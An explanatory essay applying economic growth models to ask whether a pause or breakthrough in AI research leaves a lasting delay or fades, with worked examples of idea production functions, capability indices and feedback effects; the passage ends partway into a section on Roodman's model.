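# Do shocks to the rate of AI progress last or fade?

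## What does it mean for a shock to AI progress to last?

Artificial intelligence has improved quickly and steadily enough that researchers now extrapolate from its past progress. A shock is an event that pushes progress off the path it would otherwise have followed. It can be a setback, such as a chip shortage or a legal pause, or a boost, such as a new training method. Economists' long-standing models of technological growth imply very different things about what follows a shock.

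Suppose the companies that build the most capable AI models all stop developing stronger ones for exactly one year, then resume. How advanced would AI be a few years later?

A year-long halt to AI progress is a transient shock if progress later returns to the path it would have followed anyway. This could happen if chip makers kept improving their chips and researchers kept having ideas during the halt, so that labs move faster than usual after the restart until they catch up. The halt has a level effect if labs pick up where they left off, at their usual speed, and stay a year behind. It has what economists call a growth effect if it permanently changes their speed. The shock is amplifying if progress speeds up later progress, because better AI brings in money and helps with the next round of research. Losing a year then also makes later progress slower than it would have been, and the gap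 widens over time. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* treats full catch-up and a restart at the old rate as two simplified models, with the truth somewhere between them.

The four paths are easiest to tell apart on a logarithmic scale, where steady percentage growth is a straight line. All four go flat for a year. The transient path then climbs steeply until it rejoins the old line. The level effect continues on a line parallel to the old one. The growth effect continues on a line with a different slope, and if that slope is shallower, the gap on the chart widens by the same amount each year. With an amplifying shock, the original path curves upward, and the delayed copy falls further below it each year.

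The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many AI tests into a single, roughly logarithmic scale. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains it, finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. Suppose the best model scores 160 points when the halt begins, close to the level in mid-2026.

| Path | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Gap at year 4 | Delay at year 4 |
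|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt, steady progress | 160 | 174 | 188 | 202 | 216 | – | – |
| Halt, then return to the old path | 160 | 160 | 181 | 202 | 216 | 0 points | none |
| Halt, then a parallel path | 160 | 160 | 174 | 188 | 202 | 14 points | 1 year |
| Halt, then a lower slope | 160 | 160 | 170 | 180 | 190 | 26 points | 1.9 years |
| No halt, accelerating progress | 160 | 174 | 195 | 227 | 274 | – | – |
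| Halt, then a widening gap | 160 | 160 | 174 | 195 | 227 | 47 points | 1 year |

All the values past the first column are invented. The lower slope is 10 points a year instead of 14. In the accelerating world, each year's gain is 50% larger than the last, which is a lot of feedback but makes the shape easy to see. A breakthrough produces the same shapes upside down.

Whether shocks last matters for policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up. If the effect of a slowdown fades, progress returns to its earlier path within a few years and the extra time is lost. If progress instead resumes its old rate without catching up, a year of restraint delays every later milestone by a year. The same question affects forecasts when progress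 speeds up, because forecasters who treat a burst as a lasting change in the rate will predict much earlier dates than those who treat it as a one-off jump.

### Events, levels and delays

A temporary event, such as the year-long halt, is different from a permanent change in conditions. A slowdown in the growth of computing power could be permanent, in which case continued slow progress would be unsurprising. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this case. It assumes that the growth rate of AI capability is proportional to that of compute, so halving one halves the other, and more distant milestones are delayed longer. This is a growth effect, but because its cause persists, it is weak evidence about what happens after a shock ends.

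A temporary event can also change conditions permanently. A one-year halt, for example, might frighten investors into expanding compute more slowly from then on. The slower growth in compute, rather than the halt itself, would then change the long-run trend in AI progress.

People also confuse the level of capability with its growth rate. On the path that returns to trend, the labs gain 21 points in year 2 instead of the normal 14 because they are making up lost ground, and by year 4 they are back to 14. An observer who saw only year 2 might mistake this catch-up for a lasting increase in the growth rate. A new algorithm that adds five points once also raises growth temporarily, to 19 points for one year, but the five points stay. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) keeps level and rate apart in its statistics. One of the curves it fits has a separate line for "reasoning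 models", which work through a problem step by step before answering. That line can differ from the older one by a one-off jump, by its slope, or by both.

The effect of a shock can be measured as a gap in capability or as a delay. On a chart of capability over time, the capability gap is the vertical distance between two paths and the delay is the horizontal distance. The current pace of progress converts one into the other. At 14 points a year, a lab that is 14 points behind is one year behind. Before reasoning models, Epoch AI estimates, the frontier gained only 6 points a year, so the same gap would have taken more than two years to close. Because the pace can change, the two measures can move in different directions. In the accelerating world of the table, the halted labs are 14 points behind after one year and 47 points behind after four, but they are exactly one year late the whole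 time. The halt's effect therefore holds steady for someone who cares about buying time, but more than triples for someone who cares about the strength of a rival's models.

### The idea production function

Which of the four paths follows a shock depends on how research turns effort into progress. Economists describe this with an idea production function:

dA/dt = θ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the stock of knowledge, or how good the technology is so far, and dA/dt is how much A grows per unit of time. R is research input, everything that goes into looking for new ideas. θ is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research.

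The exponent λ (lambda) is the return to research input, meaning the percentage rise in new ideas from one percent more input at a given moment. With λ = 0.5, doubling R yields only about 41 percent more ideas. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) describe a λ below one as a case in which researchers duplicate each other's work, and a λ above one as a case in which they make each other more productive.

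The exponent β (beta) is difficulty, or how fast new ideas become harder to find as knowledge grows. Its role is clearer after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left-hand side into a growth rate:

growth rate of A = θ R^λ A^(−β)

With β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given research input can sustain. If λ is 0.5, research input then has to quadruple each time A doubles to keep growth constant. Trammell and Korinek, who write φ for 1 − β, distinguish three cases for a research workforce of constant size. Growth falls toward zero if β is above zero, stays constant if β is exactly zero, which they call a knife-edge case, and accelerates if β is below zero.

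During the one-year halt, R is at or near zero, and θ, λ and β don't change. A permanent rule that made experiments more cumbersome would lower θ instead. How A changes after the halt depends on β and on whether R responds to A.

### What A and R stand for in AI

In the narrow reading, A is the quality of algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) defines algorithmic progress as a fall in the computation a developer needs to train a model of given capability. If last year's result now takes a sixth of the computation, algorithms have become six times better. The paper's central estimate is a sixfold improvement per year, with a range from one (no progress) to fifty.

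The broader reading is effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. A model trained with ten times the computation, on algorithms six times as efficient, has sixty times the effective compute. Buying more chips counts as progress in A under this reading but not under the narrow one. The choice matters for the halt because a ban on large training runs freezes effective compute at once while leaving people free to work on algorithms.

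In AI, R has three main parts: human researchers and engineers; experiment compute, which is the chip time they use to try out ideas, as opposed to the final training run; and AI labour, which is the research and coding that AI models now do. AI labour makes AI unusual among technologies, because the output of the research, A, is also an input to it. Combining all three parts into a single R is convenient but hides a possible bottleneck, because twice as many researchers sharing the same chips may not achieve much more.

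Outsiders have little evidence about R, so for now any estimate of it is partly a guess. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish, among other things, how much of their research AI performs and how they divide up their compute, and it gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. The evaluation group METR got much closer access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

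### The yardsticks

A is hard to observe too, and researchers use several stand-ins.

The ECI rests on the method that Ho and colleagues developed. Individual tests, or benchmarks, are useful only for a short time: early models all score near zero and later ones near 100 percent. The method joins many of them together by assuming that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α(C − D))

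C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the S-curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. A computer then finds the values that best reproduce all known scores. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that have no benchmarks in common can still get comparable capability values through other models that share benchmarks with each of them.

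The scale's zero point is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, but this doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15 percent more capable. The spacing of the points also depends on the assumed S-curve, so a pace of 14 points a year is steady only under that assumption. A single number also can't capture differences between skills. Claude models did better than the method predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Finally, the scores are noisy. Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at 162.5 points with a 90 percent interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That range equals more than five months of progress at the recent pace, so a small shock could easily go undetected.

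The time horizon has a more natural unit. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR describes how it pays skilled people to do software tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve that predicts an AI's chance of success from the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. For GPT-5 it was about two hours and 17 minutes. The figure measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. It also comes from tidy, self-contained tasks, mostly in programming, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do everything a person does in a working day. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

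The same progress can look steady or accelerating, depending on which of these measures is used. Ho and colleagues found that capability C rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and that the time horizon in minutes is roughly exp(3.69C − 4.58), a formula that accounts for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. On their original scale, the frontier gained 0.55 units a year. By the formula, that multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 each year, from one hour to 7.6 hours, then 58, then 440. Effective compute multiplies by about 26 a year under their central estimate of how capability rises with compute, though their estimates for separate model families would allow anything from 16 to nearly 100. Over the same three years, progress is a straight line on the capability index and a steep curve in hours, but plotting the logarithm of the hours gives a straight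 line again.

A shock with a lasting but constant effect can look like an amplifying one if capability is measured in hours. If a lab runs exactly one year late, it stays 0.55 units behind on the capability index forever, which is a level effect. In hours, the gap grows from 6.6 when the leader reaches 7.6 hours to more than 380 when the leader reaches 440, although the ratio between the two labs stays constant.

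The value of β also depends on the measure of progress. By the same formulas, the time horizon grows as effective compute to the power 0.62, so β is about 1.6 times as large when measured on the time horizon as when measured on effective compute. Its sign, which matters most, is the same on both measures.

Some measures of AI progress have no fixed conversion rate between them. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it to solve problems. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives the example of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Loss can also change sharply while the ECI trend stays the same. *Interpreting a recent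 acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, yet Epoch AI still drew the ECI frontier as a straight line through this acceleration.

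## When does a shock fade?

A shock fades if falling behind makes progress faster. Economists first worked out how this can happen for physical capital (machines, buildings and roads), and much of the reasoning also applies to research.

Suppose an earthquake destroys half of a country's capital. In the model that Solow (1956) set out in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, people save and invest a fixed share of what they produce, and the labour force grows at a constant rate n whatever happens to the economy. Capital per worker then changes as follows:

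change in capital per worker = (saving rate × output per worker) − (n × capital per worker)

The first term is new investment, and the second is the capital that new workers need. Each extra unit of capital adds less to output than the one before, so the two terms cancel at one level of capital per worker. Below that level, investment exceeds what new workers need, so capital per worker rises. Above it, capital per worker falls.

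If output per worker varies with the cube root of capital per worker, a common assumption, then losing half the capital lowers output by only 21 percent. Investment also drops by 21 percent, but it adds to a stock that is half as large, so capital grows 59 percent faster than it did before the earthquake. This extra growth shrinks as the country rebuilds and disappears once capital is back on its old path.

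An economy does not always recover from a shock. Solow also drew a case in which output per worker rises unevenly with capital per worker, so there are three levels of capital per worker at which investment is just enough to equip new workers. The lowest and highest levels are stable, but at the middle one any small disturbance grows. A country at the high level that loses enough capital to fall below the middle one ends up at the low level. It is permanently poorer, although its growth rate eventually returns to normal.

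After an earthquake, people still know how to rebuild what was destroyed. After a halt to AI research, no one has the ideas that researchers would have found during the halt, so labs can't copy them as a follower copies a leader. Whether AI progress returns to its old path depends on how quickly researchers find new ideas when they are behind that path.

### Why missed research matters less over time

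In Paul Romer's 1990 growth theory, a larger research workforce permanently raises the rate of growth. This is the case β = 0 in the idea production function, where the growth rate of A is θR^λ. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this prediction. For example, the number of transistors on a computer chip grew at a steady 35 percent a year from the early 1970s, while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold (Jones, 2021, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*). If ideas had not become harder to find, the growth rate would have risen 18-fold too.

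Jones's alternative keeps β above zero. Research still produces all the progress, but the long-run rate depends on how fast research input grows, which is set outside the model. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth.

The growth rate of A is θR^λ A^(−β). Suppose research input R grows at rate n. More input pushes the growth rate up, in proportion to λn. Rising difficulty pushes it down, in proportion to β times the growth rate itself. When A grows slowly, the upward push is stronger and growth speeds up. When A grows fast, difficulty rises quickly and growth slows down. The two balance when A grows at

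g* = λn/β

Pichler, Lafond and Farmer use the same equation in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics* (2020). They note that growth converges to this rate from any starting point, as long as ideas get harder to find. Under that condition, growth therefore returns to this rate after large shocks as well as small ones.

Now let x be the gap between A and its long-run path, measured in logarithms, so that x = −0.1 means A is about 10 percent below the path. On the path, A grows at g*. Off the path, ideas are easier or harder to find than they would normally be at that date, and A grows at g* e^(−βx). The gap therefore changes at the rate

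dx/dt = g* (e^(−βx) − 1)

For small gaps, this is approximately

dx/dt = −βg*x = −λn·x

The gap shrinks by a constant fraction per unit of time, like a radioactive substance, and its half-life is

half-life = ln 2 / (λn)

How fast a shock fades does not depend on β, which measures how steeply difficulty rises, because two effects cancel exactly. When difficulty rises steeply, a technology that has fallen behind has a larger supply of easy ideas, which makes the shock fade faster. But steep difficulty also slows normal growth, which makes the shock fade more slowly.

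Jones's exact solution of the equation gives a more intuitive explanation:

A^β = (starting A)^β + β × (all effective research done since the start)

Effective research is θR^λ added up over time. The state of the technology depends only on this total, not on when the research was done. A one-year halt removes one year's research from the total. The missing amount stays fixed while the total grows at the rate λn, so its share of the total shrinks. The value of β determines how much capability a given total produces, but doesn't affect how fast that share shrinks.

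Jones's survey includes a table that seems to contradict this. It lists half-lives from 4 to 203 years, with the long ones at low values of β. But the table holds long-run growth at one percent a year throughout, and since g* = λn/β, a higher β is then possible only if λn is higher as well. At β = 3 the table implies a λn of 3 percent a year, and at β = 0.2 it implies only 0.2 percent. The growth of research input explains the difference. (Jones measures how long the growth rate, rather than the level of technology, takes to return halfway to normal, but for small shocks the two half-lives are the same.)

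In the economy as a whole, research input grows slowly, so shocks last for decades. In Jones's rough accounting for the United States since the 1950s, research input grows about 3 percent a year, which gives a half-life of 23 years if λ = 1. Slow adjustment can make temporary influences look permanent. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, took rising education and research intensity as signs that the US economy was far from its long-run path. The 2021 survey attributes more than 80 percent of growth in US income per person since 1950 to changes that, in the model, cannot raise growth forever, such as more schooling, a larger share of people in research and a better match between people and jobs.

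### A one-year halt in AI research

AI's research inputs have grown much faster than those of the wider economy, so the same formula gives a much shorter half-life. Purely as an illustration, suppose λ = 0.6, β = 1, and research input grows 2.5-fold a year, so that n = ln 2.5 = 0.92. Then λn is 0.55, A normally grows by 73 percent a year, and the half-life of a small shock is 1.3 years.

Suppose all AI research stops for one year while the inputs keep growing. Chip factories keep running, data centres open on schedule and universities keep training researchers. This creates an overhang, unused capacity that builds up during a pause and allows rapid progress afterwards. When research resumes, A is the same as it was a year earlier, so it is one year's growth below its path and x0 = −0.55.

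The approximation above is too rough for such a large gap, but an exact solution exists. Define u = e^(βx), which equals 1 when A is on its path. Substituting it into the equation for dx/dt gives du/dt = λn(1 − u), so the distance between u and 1 shrinks at exactly the rate λn. Writing the result in terms of x gives

e^(βx) = 1 − (1 − e^(βx0)) e^(−λnt)

where t is the time since the restart. At t = 0, e^(βx0) is e^(−0.55) = 0.577, so A is 42 percent below its path. Each further year multiplies this shortfall by another 0.577. It is 24 percent after one year, 14 percent after two and 8 percent after three.

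The same solution gives the delay. After one year, e^(βx) is 0.756, so x is −0.28. At the normal growth rate of 0.55 a year, a gap of 0.28 is a delay of 0.51 years. The delay falls to 0.28 years after two years and 0.15 after three.

Labs catch up because they return to the same problems with more resources. When they restart, they have 2.5 times the research input they had before the halt, and new ideas are no harder to find. Since 2.5^0.6 is 1.73, they find ideas 73 percent faster than before. AI makes about 1.5 years' worth of normal progress in the first year after the restart, 1.23 years' worth in the second and 1.12 in the third.

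A different β would change how far the halt puts capability below its path, but not how long the delay lasts. With β = 0.5, A would normally triple every year, so a year's halt would leave it two thirds below its path instead of 42 percent. The delay would still be 0.51 years after one year and 0.28 after two.

The half-life is much more sensitive to how fast inputs grow. It would be 2.8 years if inputs grew 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, and 12 years if they grew by 10 percent a year.

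### When the halt also stops the inputs

Now suppose that investors cancel data centres during the halt, chip makers stop expanding and students choose other fields, so that research input also stays where it was. When research resumes, both A and R have the values they had a year earlier. The equation does not depend on the date, so the same A and R lead to the same progress. AI then follows its original path exactly one year late, and the delay is permanent.

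The half-life formula still holds in this case. It describes how fast A returns to the path that research input supports, but here that path has moved back by a year, so A is already on it.

Between these extremes, some of the delay fades and some of it lasts. If inputs grow at half their usual rate during the halt, they rise 1.58-fold instead of 2.5-fold. This leaves them half a year behind schedule at the end of the year, and AI also ends up half a year late.

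| Time since restart | Delay if inputs kept growing | Delay if inputs grew at half the usual rate | Delay if inputs stopped growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 1.00 years | 1.00 years | 1.00 years |
| 1 year | 0.51 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 2 years | 0.28 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 3 years | 0.15 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Long run | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In general, the permanent part of the delay equals how far inputs remain behind their original schedule. If investors later made up for the cancelled data centres and inputs returned to that schedule, none of the delay would be permanent.

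The same one-year halt can therefore be a transient shock or have a level effect, depending on what happens to chips, money and people during it. Proposals for a pause differ in which of these three they would restrict.

### Bursts and breakthroughs

The effect of a temporary boost to research also fades. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, simulate an economy that combines Solow's capital accumulation with semi-endogenous research. A fixed share of workers does research, a fixed share of savings pays for it, and the population grows by 2 percent a year. Raising research's share of savings from 20 to 35 percent raises technology growth by up to 0.67 percentage points, compared with a long-run rate of 1.3 percent. If the share returns to 20 percent after ten years, growth falls below its long-run rate, in a dip that mirrors the earlier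 rise, and then recovers, so the boost has no lasting effect. The recovery is slow because the population grows slowly, and the paper's baseline values imply a half-life of roughly 19 years.

The dip occurs because the burst used up ideas that researchers would otherwise have found later. Once effort returns to normal, researchers face harder problems than they would have faced then without the burst. They keep everything they discovered, so the technology doesn't get worse, but progress is slower until the technology is only as advanced as it would have been without the burst.

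Both phases are shorter in the AI example. Suppose research input is twice its normal level for one year and then returns to its old schedule. The rate of progress jumps to 1.52 times normal, falls to 1.24 times by the end of the year as ideas become harder to find, and drops to 0.82 times when the extra input ends. AI is about four months ahead of its old path at the end of that year, but less than one month ahead three years later.

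If research input instead stays at twice its old path for good, the gain is lasting but limited. Inputs that grow 2.5-fold a year take about nine months to double, so a permanent doubling puts them nine months ahead of schedule. AI also ends up nine months ahead and then grows at its old rate. Similarly, in simulations by Le Van and colleagues, permanently doubling research efficiency raises technology growth by 2.69 percentage points at first but does not change it in the long run. By contrast, raising population growth from 2 to 3 percent a year permanently adds 0.64 points to technology growth, because it makes research input grow faster.

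A breakthrough can also raise A directly, without any change in research effort. Suppose a new algorithm doubles A overnight in the AI example, a gain that normally takes 1.26 years. Because β = 1, growth falls to half its normal rate and then gradually recovers. The lead takes 1.6 years to halve.

A setback that halves A is equally large on a logarithmic scale, but its effect fades faster, and the delay halves in just under a year. In this model, the effects of large breakthroughs last somewhat longer than those of equally large setbacks because growth can rise far above normal when ideas are easy to find but can't fall below zero when they are hard to find.

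### What the result depends on

A shock fades only if research input keeps growing. As the growth rate n approaches zero, the half-life becomes infinitely long. If input is constant, a lab that stops for a year stays a year behind forever, although the capability gap narrows because progress slows. If input shrinks steadily, the loss is worse. Jones shows that A then approaches a ceiling, which depends on the total research people will ever do. A missed year permanently lowers that ceiling.

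The example also assumes that the halt destroys no know-how. Suppose a tenth of A disappeared because teams broke up and nobody had written down what they knew. AI would restart 1.2 years behind schedule instead of one year. Most of the extra loss would fade too, leaving a delay of 0.18 years instead of 0.15 after three years. Losing research capacity has a more lasting effect. If enough researchers left the field to keep R permanently 20 percent below its old path, AI would remain about three months behind.

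Labs must also be able to use all the accumulated input as soon as they restart. In practice, they would need time to install chips and train new staff, so catch-up would start more slowly than in the example. Better algorithms and better chips may also depend on each other. Pichler and colleagues model a network of technologies in which each draws on the others' knowledge. Faster research in one speeds up its neighbours, which in turn affect the first, so the path back after a shock is more complicated than a single half-life can describe.

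Technology can overshoot its old path as it returns to it. In a model by Le Van and colleagues, technology can swing above and below its path indefinitely if half of all knowledge becomes obsolete every period and β is above roughly 4. When technology is ahead of its path, new ideas become too scarce to replace the knowledge going out of date. Technology then falls behind, and new ideas become plentiful again. Le Van and colleagues describe these settings as a theoretical stress test rather than a realistic calibration. Without obsolescence, the equation used here never overshoots.

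The most important assumption for AI is that inputs grow regardless of AI's own progress. Many growth models drop or weaken this assumption. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) let the number of researchers grow at a rate set outside the model, while economic output pays for research equipment. In the model by Le Van and colleagues, output also funds part of the research. Both models can still settle at a stable growth rate, as long as rising difficulty outweighs the feedback from output to research. But n counts only the growth in inputs that would happen without AI progress. If AI's own success pays for much of the 2.5-fold yearly increase in the example, the correct n is well below 0.92 and the half-life is longer than 1.3 years.

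## When does a shock last or grow?

A shock to AI progress lasts longer when the research behind that progress depends on AI. If AI companies pay for chips and researchers with revenue from their models, and the models do part of the research, a setback to AI also reduces the resources the companies need to make up for it. Economists have studied this kind of feedback for decades, mostly in whole economies, because ideas tend to produce it.

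### Why a bigger market produces more ideas

Any number of people can use the design for a drill at the same time, so the cost of inventing something doesn't depend on how many people will use it. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, takes this point from Kenneth Arrow and Paul Romer. Suppose an algorithm costs $10 million to find and saves each user $1,000 a year. It pays for itself in ten years with a thousand users and in less than four days with a million. A larger market therefore makes new ideas more profitable and draws in more research, which economists call the market-size effect.

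The same property can make a whole economy's growth speed up. If technology stays the same, doubling all the workers, machines and skills doubles output, like building a second copy of the economy. If technology doubles as well, output quadruples. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, gives an example in which each unit of output adds one unit to every input, including technology, over a generation. An economy that starts with one unit of everything produces 4 units of output after one generation and 36 after two, so output grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

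Medicines provide direct evidence for the market-size effect. In *Market Size in Innovation*, Acemoglu and Linn (2004) estimated how the potential market for each category of drug changed as the baby boomers grew older, holding fixed how much each age group used each category. They used changes in the population's age because these have nothing to do with pharmaceutical science, whereas sales also rise when drugs improve. New drug approvals in the US fell in categories used mostly by the young and rose in those used mostly by the middle-aged. A 1 percent increase in the potential market led to about 4 percent more new non-generic drugs, and 4 to 6 percent more drugs with an active ingredient new to the US market.

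That response is less dramatic than it looks because, in other data, a 1 percent larger potential market went with an actual market about 4 percent larger. Innovation therefore rose roughly in proportion to the actual market. Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, later found a much weaker response, with a 1 percent larger expected market bringing only 0.23 percent more new drugs. On that estimate, doubling the market yields 17 percent more drugs, compared with 100 percent more if the response were proportional. Dubois and colleagues note that a less than proportional response is plausible if the industry is running out of easy discoveries.

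Both studies find that larger markets lead to more innovation, but their estimates of how much differ widely. They also cover only the step from a larger market to new ideas. For AI progress to lead to more AI progress, better AI must also bring in more money or do more of the research.

### Permanent effects in Romer's model

Romer's 1990 paper, *Endogenous Technological Change*, attributes growth to research that companies do because they can charge for the results. His model is the case β = 0 from the previous section, in which the growth rate of A depends only on research input (Romer sets λ = 1). If A falls behind its old path, it therefore grows at the same rate as it would have on that path and stays the same percentage behind.

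Suppose AI worked this way, with constant research input, normal growth of 0.55 a year and λ = 0.6. Doubling research input for one year would raise growth to 0.83 for that year. AI would end up 33 percent above its old path, or about six months ahead, and would keep that lead forever. In the previous section, where β was 1, a similar burst put AI four months ahead, and the lead shrank to less than one month within three years.

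In Romer's model, a temporary boost thus has a level effect, while a permanent boost has a growth effect. If research input stayed doubled, growth would stay at 0.83, and AI would move another six months ahead of its old path every year.

Jones's evidence, such as the 18-fold rise in research effort behind steady progress in computer chips, counts against β = 0, the case where ideas don't get harder to find. But shocks can also last when ideas get harder to find, if progress brings in enough extra research to compensate.

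### Population and ideas

Kremer's model of long-run history contains this feedback. Kremer assumes that for most of history, better technology led to more people instead of higher incomes, because population grew until food was scarce again. The larger population then produced more ideas.

The strength of this feedback depends on land's share of the value of production. If that share is a third, 1 percent better technology supports 3 percent more people, so μ, the feedback strength, is 3. Each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are, so λ is 1. In Kremer's simplest version, β is zero, and a population twice as large grows twice as fast. In a version with β = 1, where ideas get harder to find, doubling the population still raises its growth rate by 59 percent, because the number of inventors rises faster than the difficulty of finding ideas.

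Estimates of world population fit this pattern for a long time. Population grew less than 0.001 percent a year before 10,000 BC, about 0.04 percent a year from then until the year 1, and 0.07 percent a year until 1600. By the 1960s it was growing about 2 percent a year. The early figures are rough, and many things besides population changed over that time.

Kremer also uses a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut off several inhabited regions from one another. If larger populations produce more ideas, larger regions should have advanced further. By 1500, the regions' technological ranking matched their ranking by land area, with Eurasia and Africa together first, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. Two rankings of four regions would match by chance 1 time in 24. Tasmanians had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the people of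 tiny Flinders Island had died out. This supports the model, although the sample is small and the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals.

The feedback later weakened because people had fewer children as incomes rose. According to Roodman, world population growth has halved since its peak of 2.1 percent in 1968. Better technology still raised output, but it no longer increased the population as quickly. Feedback that lasted for thousands of years can therefore end even without a physical limit on ideas.

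### Adding feedback to the equation

The idea production function needs only one change to include feedback. Let research input R have an outside part N, which grows at rate n whatever AI does, and a part that depends on AI's capability:

R = N A^μ

If AI becomes one percent more capable, research input rises by μ percent through revenue, investment or automation. Substituting this into the equation for growth gives

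growth rate of A = θ N^λ A^s, where s = λμ − β

One percent more capability raises research input by μ percent, which speeds up progress by λμ percent. It also makes new ideas harder to find, which slows progress by β percent. Net feedback s is the difference, λμ − β. An AI that has fallen behind its path grows faster than normal if s is negative and more slowly if s is positive.

When s is negative and n is positive, A settles at a growth rate of λn/(−s). Let x again be the gap from that path in logarithms. For small gaps,

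dx/dt = s × [λn/(−s)] × x = −λn·x

The gap fades at the rate λn, as it did without feedback, but n is now only the growth in inputs that comes from outside AI. Net feedback s cancels out of the half-life, just as β did.

In the AI example, how long a shock lasts depends on how much of the growth in research input comes from AI's own success. Research input grew 2.5-fold a year, a continuous rate of 0.92, with λ = 0.6 and β = 1. If all of that growth comes from outside, s is −1 and a small shock has a half-life of 1.3 years. If half of it comes from AI's own success, n is 0.46, s is −0.5 and the half-life is 2.5 years. If all of it comes from AI's own success, n and s are both zero and the shock never fades. All three cases look the same before the halt, with inputs growing 2.5-fold a year and AI improving by 73 percent a year.

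| Time since a one-year halt ended | Delay if all input growth is outside | Delay if half is outside | Delay if none is outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 1.00 years | 1.00 years | 1.00 years |
| 1 year | 0.51 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 2 years | 0.28 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 3 years | 0.15 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Half-life of a small shock | 1.3 years | 2.5 years | infinite |

In the middle column, inputs grow 1.58-fold during the halt instead of 2.5-fold, because the half that depends on AI's success stops growing. In a case in the previous section, the same shortfall made half a year of the delay permanent. Here the whole delay eventually fades, because the missing inputs return as AI recovers. Losing revenue only while a company's models are behind is therefore less damaging than never building a data centre.

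The table below shows how the results differ for the other combinations of s and n. In it, the outside part of research input keeps growing during the halt if n is positive, and the capability gap is on a logarithmic scale.

| Net feedback | No outside input growth (n = 0) | Outside input growth (n > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| s negative | The delay stays the same and the capability gap narrows | The delay and the capability gap both fade |
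| s zero | The delay and the capability gap both stay the same | The capability gap stays the same and the delay shrinks, because growth speeds up |
| s positive | The delay stays the same and the capability gap widens | The capability gap widens, but the delay shrinks |

Both s and n therefore matter for AI. Estimates of s are the subject of the next section.

### A halt when progress accelerates

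Suppose now that s is 0.5, A starts at 1 and grows at an initial rate of 0.55 a year, and no inputs grow from outside. Each doubling of A raises its growth rate by 41 percent. The exact solution is

A^(−0.5) = 1 − 0.5 × 0.55 × t

The right-hand side reaches zero after 3.6 years, when A becomes infinite. Economists call this a finite-time singularity. Exponential growth eventually exceeds any fixed level, but it remains finite at every date.

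A one-year halt at the start delays the singularity from 3.6 years to 4.6. No inputs build up during the halt, so AI then follows its original path one year late.

The halted AI falls increasingly far behind in capability. AI without the halt would be 1.9 times as advanced at the end of the first year (a logarithmic gap of 0.64), 2.6 times at the end of the second, and 6.6 times at the end of the third (a gap of 1.89).

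| Years since the halt began | Log gap if s = −0.5 | Log gap if s = 0 | Log gap if s = 0.5 | Delay in all three cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 1 year |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1 year |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 1.89 | 1 year |

Whether a shock lasts or grows can depend on whether it is measured in time or in capability. If a shock delays AI by a fixed one year, the capability gap at any date equals the progress AI would have made over the previous twelve months without the shock. The gap grows if progress accelerates and shrinks if progress slows.

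If outside inputs keep growing during a halt, the halt delays the singularity by less than its own length. Suppose s is still 0.5 but N grows at 0.46 a year, including during a one-year halt. The singularity would then arrive after just over 3 years instead of 2.5, a delay of about half a year. Although part of the delay fades, the capability gap still widens without limit as the singularity approaches.

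Breakthroughs work the same way in reverse. With no outside growth, an algorithm that doubled A at the start would bring the singularity forward by almost 13 months, which is how long A would otherwise have taken to double. The lead in time would stay the same, but the gap in capability would grow every year.

### When shocks arrive all the time

In reality progress takes many shocks, good and bad, and Roodman studied what they do to an economy that feeds on itself. His model covers gross world product, the value of everything the world produces, since 10,000 BC. Roughly, it assumes that

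growth rate of output = a constant × output^B + steady gains or losses + random shocks

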